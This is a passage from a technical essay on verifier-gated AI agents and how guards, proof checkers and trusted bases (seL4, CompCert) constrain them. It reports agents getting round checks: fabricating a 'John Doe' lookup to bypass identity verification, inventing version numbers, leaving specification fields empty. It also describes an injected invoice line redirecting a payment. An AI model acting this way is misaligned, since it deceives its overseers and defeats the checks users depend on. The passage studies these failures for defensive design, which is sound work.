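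The strength of the guarantee also depends on how much the interface allows. An agent that can only read files in one folder can't send an email, however clever it is. But if the approved list includes a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands, the agent can delete the folder or upload it somewhere, and the framework's check will still correctly pass because the agent used an approved tool. This is a problem for programming agents because a shell is one of their most useful tools.

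The project also shows that a rule can fail to cover an effect even when the effect stays within the interface. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the formal specification from a template. One test program had important actions that matched no field in the template. When the AI models could read the program's source code, they left the template's field empty. The safety rule covered only recorded entries, so with no entries it was trivially true. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of the project's quality checks. The Airlock's requirement that a tool's model list at least one outcome guards against a similar problem.

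### Asking questions

A program searching for a proof can query Mathlib any number of times without affecting anyone, but an agent's queries go to other people's computers and can reveal private information. If a family's agent asks hotels near a cancer clinic for a wheelchair-accessible room, the hotels learn something about the family's health before anyone has made a booking.

Ciliberto and colleagues therefore treat a query as a tool call that needs its own proof. A contract might allow a query q from state s only if

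ReadOnly(q) and spent(s) + κ(q) ≤ B,

where κ(q) is the most that the query can cost, even if it fails, and B is the spending limit. If the agent has spent €40 of a €50 research budget, it can't run a database search that may cost €15, even if such a search usually costs €1. Disclosure needs a separate clause, since a query that changes nothing can still reveal a lot.

The answers also support only limited conclusions. A request that times out is not evidence that no matching record exists, and a hotel that reports a free room hasn't reserved it. An agent can often make a proof easier by finding out more, but each extra question takes time, costs money or reveals private information.

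### When the facts change after the check

Programmers have long known about the gap between checking a condition and acting on it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this gap matters for agents that manage computer systems, across sixteen operations such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting somebody access.

In one case, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to put it into use. Before the agent acts, another program changes the snapshot's record. The change may be harmless, such as an audit note, or it may record that a new validation has failed.

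Zheng and colleagues scripted correct actions and timed the other program to interfere at the worst possible moment. When the system checked the conditions and then wrote the change as a separate step, 45.5 percent of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check.

Three other methods checked at the moment of writing. None of them allowed an unsafe write under the conditions they were built for, but they differed greatly in how much useful work they blocked:

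| What has to be true at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Trials that ended in safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record that the agent read has not changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The safety conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

Checking the safety conditions themselves works best, but only for conditions that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that the written conditions didn't cover, and all five got through.

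They found another weakness when they let language models supply part of the check. Each record had a version number, which the model was supposed to copy into its proposal so that the system could tell whether the record had changed. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7 percent of its proposals. Sometimes the other program's change brought the record's version to the number the model had made up, and the unsafe write went through. The problem disappeared when the system used its own note of which version the model had read. For the same reason, the Airlock writes the statement to be proved instead of accepting one from the agent.

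### Proofs with an expiry window

Writing a proof can take much longer than writing a version number, and the Airlock can't keep everything else from changing in the meantime. The control routine keeps running while the agent works on a proof and Lean checks it, and after each step of the routine the Airlock publishes a new, numbered view of the records.

A request from the agent specifies the view it is based on and an allowance of n control steps. The proof must show that, for every state s that satisfies the contract and matches the view, the call is safe when it starts from s or from any state the control routine can reach from s in at most n steps. The Airlock rejects the request if, since that view, more than n control steps have passed or another of the agent's calls has run.

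The agent with the rented computers shows how this works. With a budget of €1,000, each ten-minute control step can add up to €20 to the bill, and the contract always keeps €30 in reserve for shutting the jobs down. The bill stands at €700, and the agent wants to buy a dataset for €150. After n more steps the bill could have grown by €20n, so the agent has to prove that

700 + 20n + 150 + 30 ≤ 1,000.

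This is true for n up to 6, so the agent has up to an hour to find the proof and get it checked. For a dataset that costs €250, n can be at most 1, so the agent has ten minutes. If it misses the window, it has to start again from a newer view, and by then a purchase that would have been safe may no longer fit the budget.

The window is measured in steps rather than minutes, so it protects the budget only if the model correctly limits how much can happen during one step. If the computer running the Airlock freezes for an hour, the jobs keep running up charges. There is also a tiny gap between the last reading and the start of the call, which designers can account for by including an upper limit on its length in the model.

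### When doing nothing does harm

A mathematician who gives up on a conjecture leaves it as open as it was. But when an agent has no accepted proof and its fallback policy takes over, its situation can change even if the policy is to do nothing.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants to pay an invoice into account B. An attacker has added a line to the invoice asking for the money to go to account C. A safeguard that blocks the transfer to C stops the theft, but the invoice stays unpaid. The PROVISO system compares the proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing or paying B. In some tests it could try both options in a copy of the environment before choosing, but the real world can't be copied this way. The system also offers no guarantee, because it learns from past outcomes which option is better. Still, Yan and colleagues are right that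 blocking an action has a downside too.

With the rented computers, waiting can break the contract, because the bill keeps rising by up to €2 a minute. The control routine therefore has to choose between waiting, stopping the jobs and ending the contract. Let b be the current bill, r the highest rate at which it can grow, h the time a shutdown takes, t the current time, d the deadline and B the budget. The routine may wait for another period p only if

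b + r(p + h) ≤ B and t + p + h ≤ d.

If only the money is running short, it stops the jobs and keeps the contract open. If time is running out, it stops the jobs and closes the contract.

A shutdown costs money too, and this is what the €30 reserve is for. The contract requires b + rh ≤ B at all times. After u minutes of shutting down, the bill has grown by at most ru, while the time still needed has fallen to h − u. The total is then at most

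b + ru + r(h − u) = b + rh,

which is the same as before. If the shutdown starts when the bill is €960, then five minutes later the bill is at most €970 and the remaining reserve is €20, so the total stays within €990.

Every call the agent makes has to leave this reserve intact. For a fallback like this, somebody has to prove in advance that the control routine can satisfy the contract starting from any state the contract allows. A self-driving car that reaches a narrow tunnel with no place to stop may have no safe fallback, so its rules would have to deal with the tunnel before it gets there. Stopping the jobs may also throw away a week of unfinished computation, a loss the budget clause doesn't account for.

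The guarantee also doesn't ensure that anything gets done. The family's contract rules out certain bad events but allows the agent to do nothing for 30 days, in which case the Airlock would refund the €300 fee and the family would have no trip. The family could end up worse off if the agent books three hotel nights and the consulate then refuses the visa. They would get the €300 back but might still owe the hotels for the rooms, even though every booking had a valid proof and the total stayed within €2,000.

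### The verifier tax

The clearest evidence so far on how blocking unsafe steps affects whole tasks comes from the customer-service study in Dantas and colleagues' review, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). *The Verifier Tax* used τ-bench, a set of simulated conversations in which a customer wants something from an airline or a shop. The agent can look up and change bookings and orders, and must follow written rules, such as confirming who the customer is before changing anything.

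The study tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. In the first, the model acted directly. In the second, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier that could reject each proposed action and give a reason. In the third, the verifier also had the company's rules in its instructions. Each model ran 165 tasks three times in each design, for a total of 2,970 conversations.

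The figure of 94 percent quoted earlier is the share of rule-breaking proposals that the verifier caught from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. The table shows how many tasks the agents finished, and how many they finished without breaking a rule along the way:

| Model and setting | Finished, no verifier | Finished safely, no verifier | Finished, verifier with rules | Finished safely, verifier with rules |
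|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier hardly changed how many tasks the agents finished, and nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes still broke a rule. The verifier also made the agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), an increase that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

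Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop came from invented details. In one conversation without a verifier, the customer didn't want to give any personal information, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The search returned an account, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. The verifier would probably have approved this search, since it was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity on the assumption that lookups are harmless. Here, though, the agent used the search to get around the identity check.

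Agents also often failed to finish the task after the verifier rejected a proposal. GPT-OSS-20B finished in about 21 percent of the airline conversations in which the verifier with rules had rejected something, and GLM-4-9B did so in only about 6 percent of its shop conversations. When the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time, which suggests that the agent was stuck in a loop.

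These results don't transfer directly to an agent with a proof checker. The verifier was a language model that could make mistakes. After three rejections, the system let the last proposal through, although this happened in only 28 conversations. Both models were far weaker than today's best, which would probably recover from a rejection more often. Dantas and colleagues point out that nobody has replicated the study.

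Sah and colleagues suggest replacing part of the verifier with an ordinary program that rejects any identifier the agent didn't get from an earlier step of the conversation. That check would have stopped the search for John Doe every time. The task would then have counted as a failure instead of an unsafe success, unless the agent persuaded a reluctant customer to prove who he was.

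## Finding and checking the proof: cost and exactness

The agent has to find a certificate for every action it proposes, and the checker has to check that certificate before the facts change. In mathematics, a proof usually takes a lot of work to find and little to check, and the kernel's answer is exact. An agent's designer can sometimes get the same combination, depending on what kind of certificate the checker accepts.

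### Search and checking times in mathematics

Finding a proof can take far more work than checking it, as the AI-generated Navier–Stokes proof shows. The proof settles whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found it 88 hours after the first agents started, which would be 880,000 agent-hours if all of them had worked the whole time. Another AI model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. For a related result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours.

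OpenAI's public repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* contains the Lean proofs of both results. The Lean Kernel Arena has a test called navier-stokes-euler, which, judging by its name, consists of the same proofs. According to the Arena, in late November 2026 Lean's official kernel took 11.2 minutes for this test and 33.7 minutes for all of Mathlib. The Arena calculates these times from the number of instructions executed, at a fixed rate of 6 billion per second, so that results from different computers are comparable. The fastest kernel in the table, nano-lean, checked Mathlib in 63 seconds.

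The official kernel takes less than 8 milliseconds per theorem, on average, to check Mathlib. If an agent's certificates were like typical Mathlib theorems, checking them would hardly slow the agent down, even if several kernels checked each one.

But a short proof can be slow to check. One of the Arena's speed tests is a valid 111-kilobyte proof that takes the official kernel 14 seconds to check and nano-lean about a thousandth of a second. A hostile agent that sent a thousand such files could keep the official kernel busy for almost four hours. The checker therefore needs a time limit and must reject any certificate that exceeds it.

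Software updates can also change checking times. RexWang (2025), in *Lean 4.22.0 performance regression with kernel type checking*, reported a proof that took seconds in older versions of Lean and about 84 seconds from version 4.22.0 onwards. The theorem was trivial, stating that inserting 1 into the set of squares from 1² to 1,000² leaves the set unchanged. A mathematician can wait 84 seconds, but an agent trying to book the last room in a hotel might lose it in that time.

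### Ways to check an action

For an agent's actions, "checking" can refer to several different procedures:

| Method | Who does the search | How the cost grows | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for each call | The agent | The search can take any length of time; checking usually grows with the length of the proof | The action obeys the specification in every case the world model allows |
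| SMT solver | The solver | Exponentially in the worst case | The same, if the solver has no relevant bug |
| Fixed rules | Nobody, because people wrote the rules beforehand | Slowly, with the number of rules | The action passes the rules |
| Model checking | A program, usually before the agent starts | Up to double for each yes-or-no fact in the model | No sequence of events in the model breaks the specification |
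| Reachability analysis | A program, beforehand or during operation | Steeply, with the number of quantities in the model | The modelled system cannot reach a forbidden state |
| Statistical bound | Testers | In inverse proportion to the risk they want to rule out | Harm is probably rare in conditions like those of the tests |

Model checking goes through every state that a finite model can reach. Suppose an agent manages 20 servers, each either on or off. There are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and a program that examines a million states per second finishes in about a second. With 40 servers there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the same program needs almost 13 days. Engineers have good methods for treating many states as one, but the number of states still grows exponentially. However, one run covers every order in which things can happen, so the agent doesn't need a certificate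 for each action, as with the verified agent framework PocketFlow.

Reachability analysis handles quantities that change continuously, such as a robot's position. Suppose a warehouse robot is 6 metres from a wall and drives towards it at between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second. After 5 seconds it has covered between 4.5 and 5.5 metres, so it can't have hit the wall. After 6 seconds the range is 5.4 to 6.6 metres, so the analysis can no longer rule out a collision, although the robot may still be 0.6 metres away. A finding that the robot is safe is therefore reliable, relative to the model, but a finding that it might collide may be a false alarm.

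The most precise methods divide each quantity into small steps and check every combination. With 100 steps per quantity, three quantities give a million combinations and six give a trillion. Methods that need less computation use simple shapes guaranteed to contain all the possible positions. These shapes are larger than necessary, so they cause more false alarms.

### Solvers and proof checkers

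With an SMT solver, the agent doesn't have to supply a proof. Suppose the family's ledger shows €1,900 reserved out of €2,000, and the agent tries to reserve another €120. A guard can use the solver to check whether the call has any outcome that brings the total above €2,000. The solver finds one, a total of €2,020. If the agent tries to reserve only €80, the solver finds no such outcome, and the guard lets the call through.

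The example shows the agent exactly what was wrong. A proof kernel can only report that a particular proof fails, which doesn't show whether the action is unsafe or the agent is just bad at proofs.

However, a solver is a much larger program to trust. On Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's chat forum, Floris van Doorn estimated that Lean's official kernel has about 20,000 lines of code and that independent checkers have 6,000 to 8,000, though he stressed that he was no great authority. Widely used SMT solvers have hundreds of thousands of lines, much of it shortcuts that speed up the search. A bug in any of these could let a forbidden action through. The guard also has to do the search itself. If each call must come with a proof, the agent spends its own time on a difficult question, but a guard with a solver has to answer the question or give up.

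Designers can combine the two by letting a solver do the search and record its reasoning. de Moura describes a Lean tool for problems about numbers stored in a fixed number of binary digits. The tool turns each problem into a long formula with yes-or-no variables and gives it to an outside solver. If the solver finds that no assignment makes the formula true, it produces a record of its reasoning. A separate checker, itself proved correct in Lean, then verifies the record. A bug in the solver can waste time but can't get a false result accepted. The tool solves 96 percent of the problems of this type in a standard collection, compared with 99 percent for the best solver. For many guards, having a much smaller trusted program would matter more than solving those extra three percent.

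The Lean tactic grind takes a similar approach. It uses methods from SMT solvers and, according to the Lean project, outputs ordinary proofs that the kernel can check. But proofs that a machine finds quickly aren't always quick to check. One Arena test, grind-field-kernel-cancel, is a 2.3-megabyte proof that takes the official kernel 25.8 seconds to check.

### Fixed rules for shell commands

Many agents work by writing shell commands, lines of text that tell a computer to run a program with certain options. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a simple program that inspects each command before it runs. It makes three checks:

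- The syntax check asks the shell itself whether the command is well formed.
- The program check looks for the program on the computer.
- The option check compares the options in the command with those in the program's help text.

The test set contained 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these commands, 1,986 were valid examples from a human-maintained collection, and the rest were versions that Althoubi had deliberately broken. The inspection program caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones. After reading a tool's help text, it typically took 2.55 milliseconds to check each command.

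The overall result combines checks that differ sharply in accuracy. The syntax and program checks never flagged a valid command, and on their own they caught half of the invalid ones. They are exact because the shell defines what counts as well formed, just as the rules of logic define what counts as a proof. The option check caught most of the rest, but it also caused all 198 false alarms, because help texts are incomplete or hard for a program to read.

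Althoubi lowered the false alarm rate to 7.0 percent by skipping one ambiguous type of option, a single dash followed by several letters. This didn't reduce the number of errors caught, but only because none of the planted errors was of this type, and a real agent could well make one. Althoubi had only 42 commands from an actual AI model, all valid, so the 95.8 percent may not hold for the mistakes real agents make.

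The inspection is also limited to testing whether a command can run as written, so a valid command that deletes the wrong folder passes. Althoubi assumes that the agent makes mistakes but does not try to get around the check.

A second experiment, on edits to program files, shows that the form of an action can matter more than the check. An agent can describe an edit by line number ("replace lines 40 to 52") or by quoting the text to replace. When the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, edits by line number silently damaged 99.1 percent of the files. Edits that had to match the quoted text exactly never ended up in the wrong place. If the text wasn't there, they failed with an error, and the agent could try again.

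Looser matching applied more changes but put 2.3 percent of single changes and 39 percent of multi-part changes in the wrong place. Althoubi's method, which rejects any doubtful match, made one such error in 8,320 trials. However, it applied only 51 percent of single changes to altered files, compared with 98 percent for loose matching. So a designer who can choose the format of an agent's actions should choose one that includes something to check against.

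### Twenty steps without a false alarm

A false alarm rate of 10 percent looks tolerable for one command. But suppose that a task takes 20 commands, that the agent gets all of them right, and that each has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm regardless of the others. The probability that the whole task gets through without an interruption is then

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percent. With the lower rate of 7 percent it is 23 percent. If the designer wants 90 percent of flawless 20-step tasks to pass untouched, the false alarm rate has to be about 0.5 percent per command.

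False alarms are probably not independent, so the real number is hard to predict. All of Althoubi's false alarms involved 95 of the 482 tools. An agent that uses none of those tools might never see a false alarm, while an agent that relies on one of them may be stopped repeatedly. If all the false alarms fell in the same tenth of tasks, the other 90 percent would have none.

After a rejection, the agent can rewrite the command and try again, but the weaker models in the verifier-tax experiments seldom went on to finish the task. Althoubi therefore suggests letting only the two exact checks block a command, while the option check just gives a warning. This would block no valid commands except in special cases, such as incomplete commands or personal abbreviations, but half of the invalid commands would run with at most a warning.

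A proof kernel has no false alarms of this kind, because it accepts every valid proof that it can check in time. But an agent with a proof checker may fail to find a proof for a safe action in time, and the same arithmetic applies. If it finds one for only 90 percent of its safe actions, and its failures are independent, then only 12 percent of its flawless 20-step plans will go through.

### Risks that add up

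The opposite mistake is to let a harmful action through. Some certificates guarantee only that harm is unlikely. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure as a strong guarantee. Such a bound can sound very reassuring for a single action.

Suppose every certificate shows that the action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and the agent takes a million actions. By a rule called the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

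P(E₁ or E₂ or … or Eₙ) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(Eₙ).

Here the sum is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. Every probability is at most 1, so the certificates together guarantee nothing. If each action's risk is exactly one in a million and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 63 percent. An agent that takes a thousand actions a day would reach a million actions in less than three years, and a thousand copies of it would reach that total in a day.

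Designers can use the union bound to limit total risk even when failures aren't independent. To keep the total risk over a million actions below 1 percent, each action may have a risk of at most one in a hundred million. Alternatively, the contract can cap total risk at 1 percent and require each certificate to prove that the risk already used plus the risk of the new action stays within the cap. With a risk of one in a million per action, the agent would have to stop after 10,000 actions. This works as long as each action's risk bound holds regardless of what happened before.

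Using a theorem a million times doesn't make an error any more likely. An exact certificate for each action has the same advantage, because the checker either has a relevant bug or doesn't. But one bug can affect every action at once.

The numbers in a probabilistic certificate can come from a world model that includes probabilities, like the greenhouse agent's. The certificate is then only as reliable as those probabilities.

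The other source is testing. If the true risk per action is p, the chance of n tests without any harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent once p is greater than about 3/n, so after n clean tests, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the risk is below about 3/n. They need about 3 million clean tests to support a claim of one in a million, and about 300 million for one in a hundred million.

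A statistical bound from ordinary use applies only to actions like those in the tests, and a capable proposer searches for unusual ones. The bound is therefore weak evidence about such an agent, and weaker still if the agent may be hostile.

### Safe actions that nobody can prove safe

No program can prove or refute every statement, so some safe actions will never get a certificate. A failed search therefore doesn't show that an action is dangerous.

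Suppose an agent with rented computers wants to run a script that somebody else wrote, and it has to prove that the script will stop before the money runs out. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. The agent may find a proof for this script, or it may search for hours without learning whether one exists.

The usual solution is to change the action. If the control routine stops every script after an hour, the agent only has to prove that the budget covers one hour, which is simple arithmetic. The agent can then no longer complete scripts that need more than an hour, even by a minute.

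Designers can also write the specification so that a program can always decide whether the obligations hold. This is possible for statements about whole numbers that use only addition, comparison and the ordinary logical words. If the statements can also include products of unknown numbers, no program can decide all of them. A program can always decide "The amount reserved plus the new payment is at most 2,000", and it can always check whether the recipient is on a short list. People also find clauses like these the easiest to state correctly. A contract made up entirely of such clauses would need a solver more than a highly capable prover.

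### Proofs that arrive too late

A correct certificate can also arrive too late. The agent with the rented computers had ten minutes to get a proof accepted for its €250 dataset, because its bill could grow by €20 in each control step and it had to keep €30 in reserve.

A faster prover helps, but it is often better to do most of the proof beforehand. Somebody can prove the following lemma once, for all values of b, n and q:

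Starting from a bill of b euros, a purchase of up to q euros is safe at any time in the next n control steps if b + 20n + q + 30 ≤ 1,000.

Proving the lemma takes some work, including an induction on the number of control steps. To get the dataset, the agent only has to fill in b = 700, n = 1 and q = 250 and show that 1,000 ≤ 1,000, which even a simple program can do in a moment. The lemma depends on the model, so if the computers become more expensive, somebody has to prove a new version.

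Mathematicians save work in the same way by building on Mathlib. The AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a large example of such reuse. Anthropic had teams of Claude agents work on it in parallel for eleven days, and people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems using a platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, the platform keeps all the statements in one shared tree linked by Lean proofs. Any agent can take up an open statement or use one that another agent has proved.

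A similar library for agents might contain lemmas about booking tools, payment ledgers and rented computers. One family's agent could use a lemma that another family's agent had proved, without either family needing to trust the other, because the kernel checks the lemma.

### Whether AI provers remove the bottleneck

Until recently, the strongest practical objection to proof-carrying agents was that proofs took too much work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) argues that this has changed. In 2005, Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours. Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken people 132,800 hours, whereas the AI took 17. He puts the reduction at four orders of magnitude.

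This exaggerates the saving, because it compares hours of paid work with elapsed hours. One reader replied that the Lean proof had used one or two million dollars' worth of computing, which would pay for roughly 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. By that estimate, the AI would cut the cost about tenfold, not ten-thousandfold. The reader gave no source, and Cook's factor of 20 is a guess, but a tenfold saving would still be large. The AI was also far quicker, which matters more than the saving to an agent whose proof has to arrive before the window closes.

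Cook also expects proofs about security policies or the maximum liability in a contract to be easier than research mathematics, and he is probably right. Showing that a €900 booking keeps the total under €2,000 is much easier than solving the Navier–Stokes problem. With lemmas prepared in advance, today's models should find most such proofs quickly.

Nobody seems to have shown this for a complete design, however. Ciliberto and colleagues report no measurements of how long their agents would search for proofs or what the search would cost. The successes in mathematics took hours or days and large budgets, but an agent that books a €90 room needs a proof within minutes, for a small fraction of €90. The key measurement is the share of safe calls for which an agent finds a proof in time, and even 90 percent may be too low for a long task.

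A better prover also can't help when the world model is too cautious, as with the database that any query might crash.

Another reader of Cook's post thinks the bottleneck will move to writing the right specification. Making proofs easier to find helps here too, because people can test drafts more often. Before signing, the family could ask an AI prover for a proof that the contract guarantees a room for every night of the trip, and the failed attempt might lead them to the missing clause about dates. But the agency's agent can use an equally good prover to search for bookings that satisfy the contract and earn the agency a commission. If nobody acting for the family has searched the clauses as thoroughly beforehand, making proofs easier to find mainly helps the agency.

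## Listing what the proof leaves assumed: seL4 and CompCert

Every guarantee about a real system depends on assumptions that nobody has proved. These assumptions make up the trusted base, and the next step in building a verifier-gated agent is to list them all. The verified programs seL4 and CompCert are examples of how to do this. seL4 is the core of an operating system, and CompCert is a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. Both have machine-checked proofs and practical uses, and researchers have spent years looking for faults in them.

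seL4 and CompCert fall between pure mathematics and agents, because their theorems depend on how a processor behaves but not on how banks, hotels or visa offices do.

### What seL4's proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does as little as an operating system's core can. It controls which programs may use which memory, processor time and communication channels, and it leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

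Its proofs form a chain:

1. The specification, a formal description of what seL4 does, prevents programs from changing data without permission (integrity), learning it without permission (confidentiality) or interfering with other programs' resources (availability).
2. The C code behaves exactly as the specification describes.
3. The machine code that runs on the processor behaves as the C code does.

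A security property of the specification therefore also holds for the machine code. An engineer can learn what seL4 will do by reading the specification instead of the code, although the chain of proofs is still incomplete for some processors and configurations.

The security proofs also depend on the system's configuration. If it gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the integrity proof doesn't protect either from the other. For some configurations, seL4's developers therefore provide a program that sets up the system to match a written description of the permissions, and they have proved that it does so correctly.

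According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and took 200,000 lines, about 27 for each line it covered. The whole project took about 25 person-years. The proofs have since grown to 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*.

Heiser notes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. This is a good reason to give an agent only a few simple tools.

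The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. In the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and the compiler. This is the project's own account, but the code and proofs are public, and a counterexample would be widely reported.

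### seL4's list of assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions:

- Assembly: about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors are correct. They mostly handle entering and leaving the kernel.
- Hardware: the processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Hardware management: the code that looks after the processor's caches (small, fast memories that hold copies of data) is correct and doesn't affect what the kernel does.
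- Boot code: about 1,200 lines of code start the kernel in a valid state.
- Virtual memory: the developers have found every condition that the kernel must meet for its own memory to behave normally.
- Direct memory access: devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, such as some network cards, are absent or behave properly.
- Side channels: the model includes every channel through which information could leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this.

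The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. The model doesn't include time, and a program can leak a secret through timing, for example by responding more slowly when the secret has a certain value. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

The virtual-memory assumption is the closest to an agent designer's problem. The developers proved that the kernel meets every condition on their list, but the proof assistant couldn't check whether the list was complete. They write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

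Two more assumptions are that the logic is consistent and that the proof assistant Isabelle checked the proof correctly. The developers think these are much less likely to fail than the seven above.

### Which assumptions the team removed

In 2009 the seL4 proof stopped at the C code, according to an older statement of the project's results. Users therefore had to trust the compiler, GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and the linker, which combines the compiled parts into one program.

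The seL4 team built tools that compare the compiled machine code with the C code and prove that the two behave alike, rather than trying to prove GCC correct. The compiler then acts as an untrusted proposer, because a mistake in its output makes the comparison fail. This works only on some processors, and it relies partly on SMT solvers, which the developers consider less trustworthy than Isabelle. A designer could use the same method to avoid trusting the compiler that builds an agent's checker.

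The list of assumptions can also grow. The seL4 team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, but the current proof leaves the boot code out.

In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced that Proofcraft had finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. The proofs now cover more on this widely used type of processor, but the list of assumptions is unchanged.

### Attacks that the proofs don't cover

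One example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The program changes data it has no permission to write, even though every step of the integrity proof is correct. The proof's model assumes that reading memory leaves it unchanged, which is true in normal use. Heiser also mentions radiation and running a processor faster than its design allows.

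Agents could have a similar problem with queries. Suppose a contract lets the agent look up hotel prices without limit because lookups are harmless in the model. If the agent makes 50,000 lookups in an hour, the booking site may block the family's account, and the family then can't cancel a room.

The proofs also don't cover timing attacks or misbehaving devices. Heiser reports that they don't yet cover versions of seL4 that run on several active cores or use the newer features for dividing up processor time. These versions are well tested, but only related versions are verified.

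### What CompCert's theorem covers

A compiler with a bug can turn a correct program into a faulty one, which would undermine any proof about the source code. CompCert translates programs written in C, and its developers used the proof assistant Rocq to prove the following theorem about it, which CompCert's manual sets out. For every source program S and compiled code C:

If CompCert turns source program S into compiled code C without reporting an error, then the observable behaviour of C improves on one of the allowed behaviours of S.

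Roughly, if the source program S never does anything the C standard leaves undefined, then the compiled code C behaves in a way that S could have. The compiler may also give up and report an error, just as an agent may fail to find a proof.

"Observable behaviour" covers a program's inputs and outputs and how it ends, but not how long it runs or how much memory it uses. The theorem would still hold if a compiled program took a thousand times longer than it should.

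CompCert's proof covers 15 translation stages, including all the optimisations, which rewrite code to make it faster. These stages run from a structured representation of the source program to a structured representation of the assembly code. Much of the translation from source text to the first representation is unverified, as is everything after the second. According to the manual, the proof covers about 90 percent of the compiler's algorithms. Some of the rest, such as the step that inserts other files into the source text, has no mathematical specification to prove it against.

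### Random tests of CompCert

Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs, for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs, so they did not need to know the right answer in advance. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler behind it almost certainly had a bug. Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, because compilers may legitimately disagree about those.

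In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs in eleven compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert also miscompiled some programs at first. One test function had to return 1 if −1 was less than or equal to a value that was always 0 or 1. It should always have returned 1, but the compiled version returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified part of CompCert that prepares the source program. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover some of the conversions that had gone wrong.

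Another fault came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction. When a program needed an unusually large block of memory, CompCert produced an instruction with a number that didn't fit. The assembler, the separate program that turns assembly code into machine code, rejected it, so no faulty program came out.

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith and found no bugs in its optimisations, though they had found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

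### CompCert's trusted base

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) went through the ways CompCert could still produce wrong code. None of the problems they found were in the verified parts. Most were in the last step, which expands the assembly code and prints it as text.

Some of these were ordinary mistakes. The compiler output a few rarely used instructions with their inputs in the wrong order. CompCert-KVX, a version that also supports another processor, output "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result.

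Other mistakes were in the specification, and these are more instructive for agents. CompCert's model records which registers (the processor's small storage slots) each instruction overwrites, and several entries were incomplete. This did no harm because the compiler never kept anything important in the missing registers. But if somebody had added a certain common optimisation, the compiler would have started producing wrong code, even though the proof of the optimisation would have succeeded. An agent's tool model can have the same kind of hidden error. For example, if it omits the fact that changing a booking cancels the free breakfast, the error can go unnoticed until a more capable agent starts changing bookings to save money.

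Another mistake came from two meanings of "invalid". CompCert-KVX's processor has an instruction that returns 0 when a program reads from an invalid address, and the model included this rule from the manual. To the processor, an address is invalid if it is outside the pages of memory the program may use, but in CompCert's model it is invalid if it is past the end of a particular block, which may be in the middle of a page. The model therefore specified a 0 where the processor could return any value. The developers corrected the model to allow any value, which is the kind of conservative model that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

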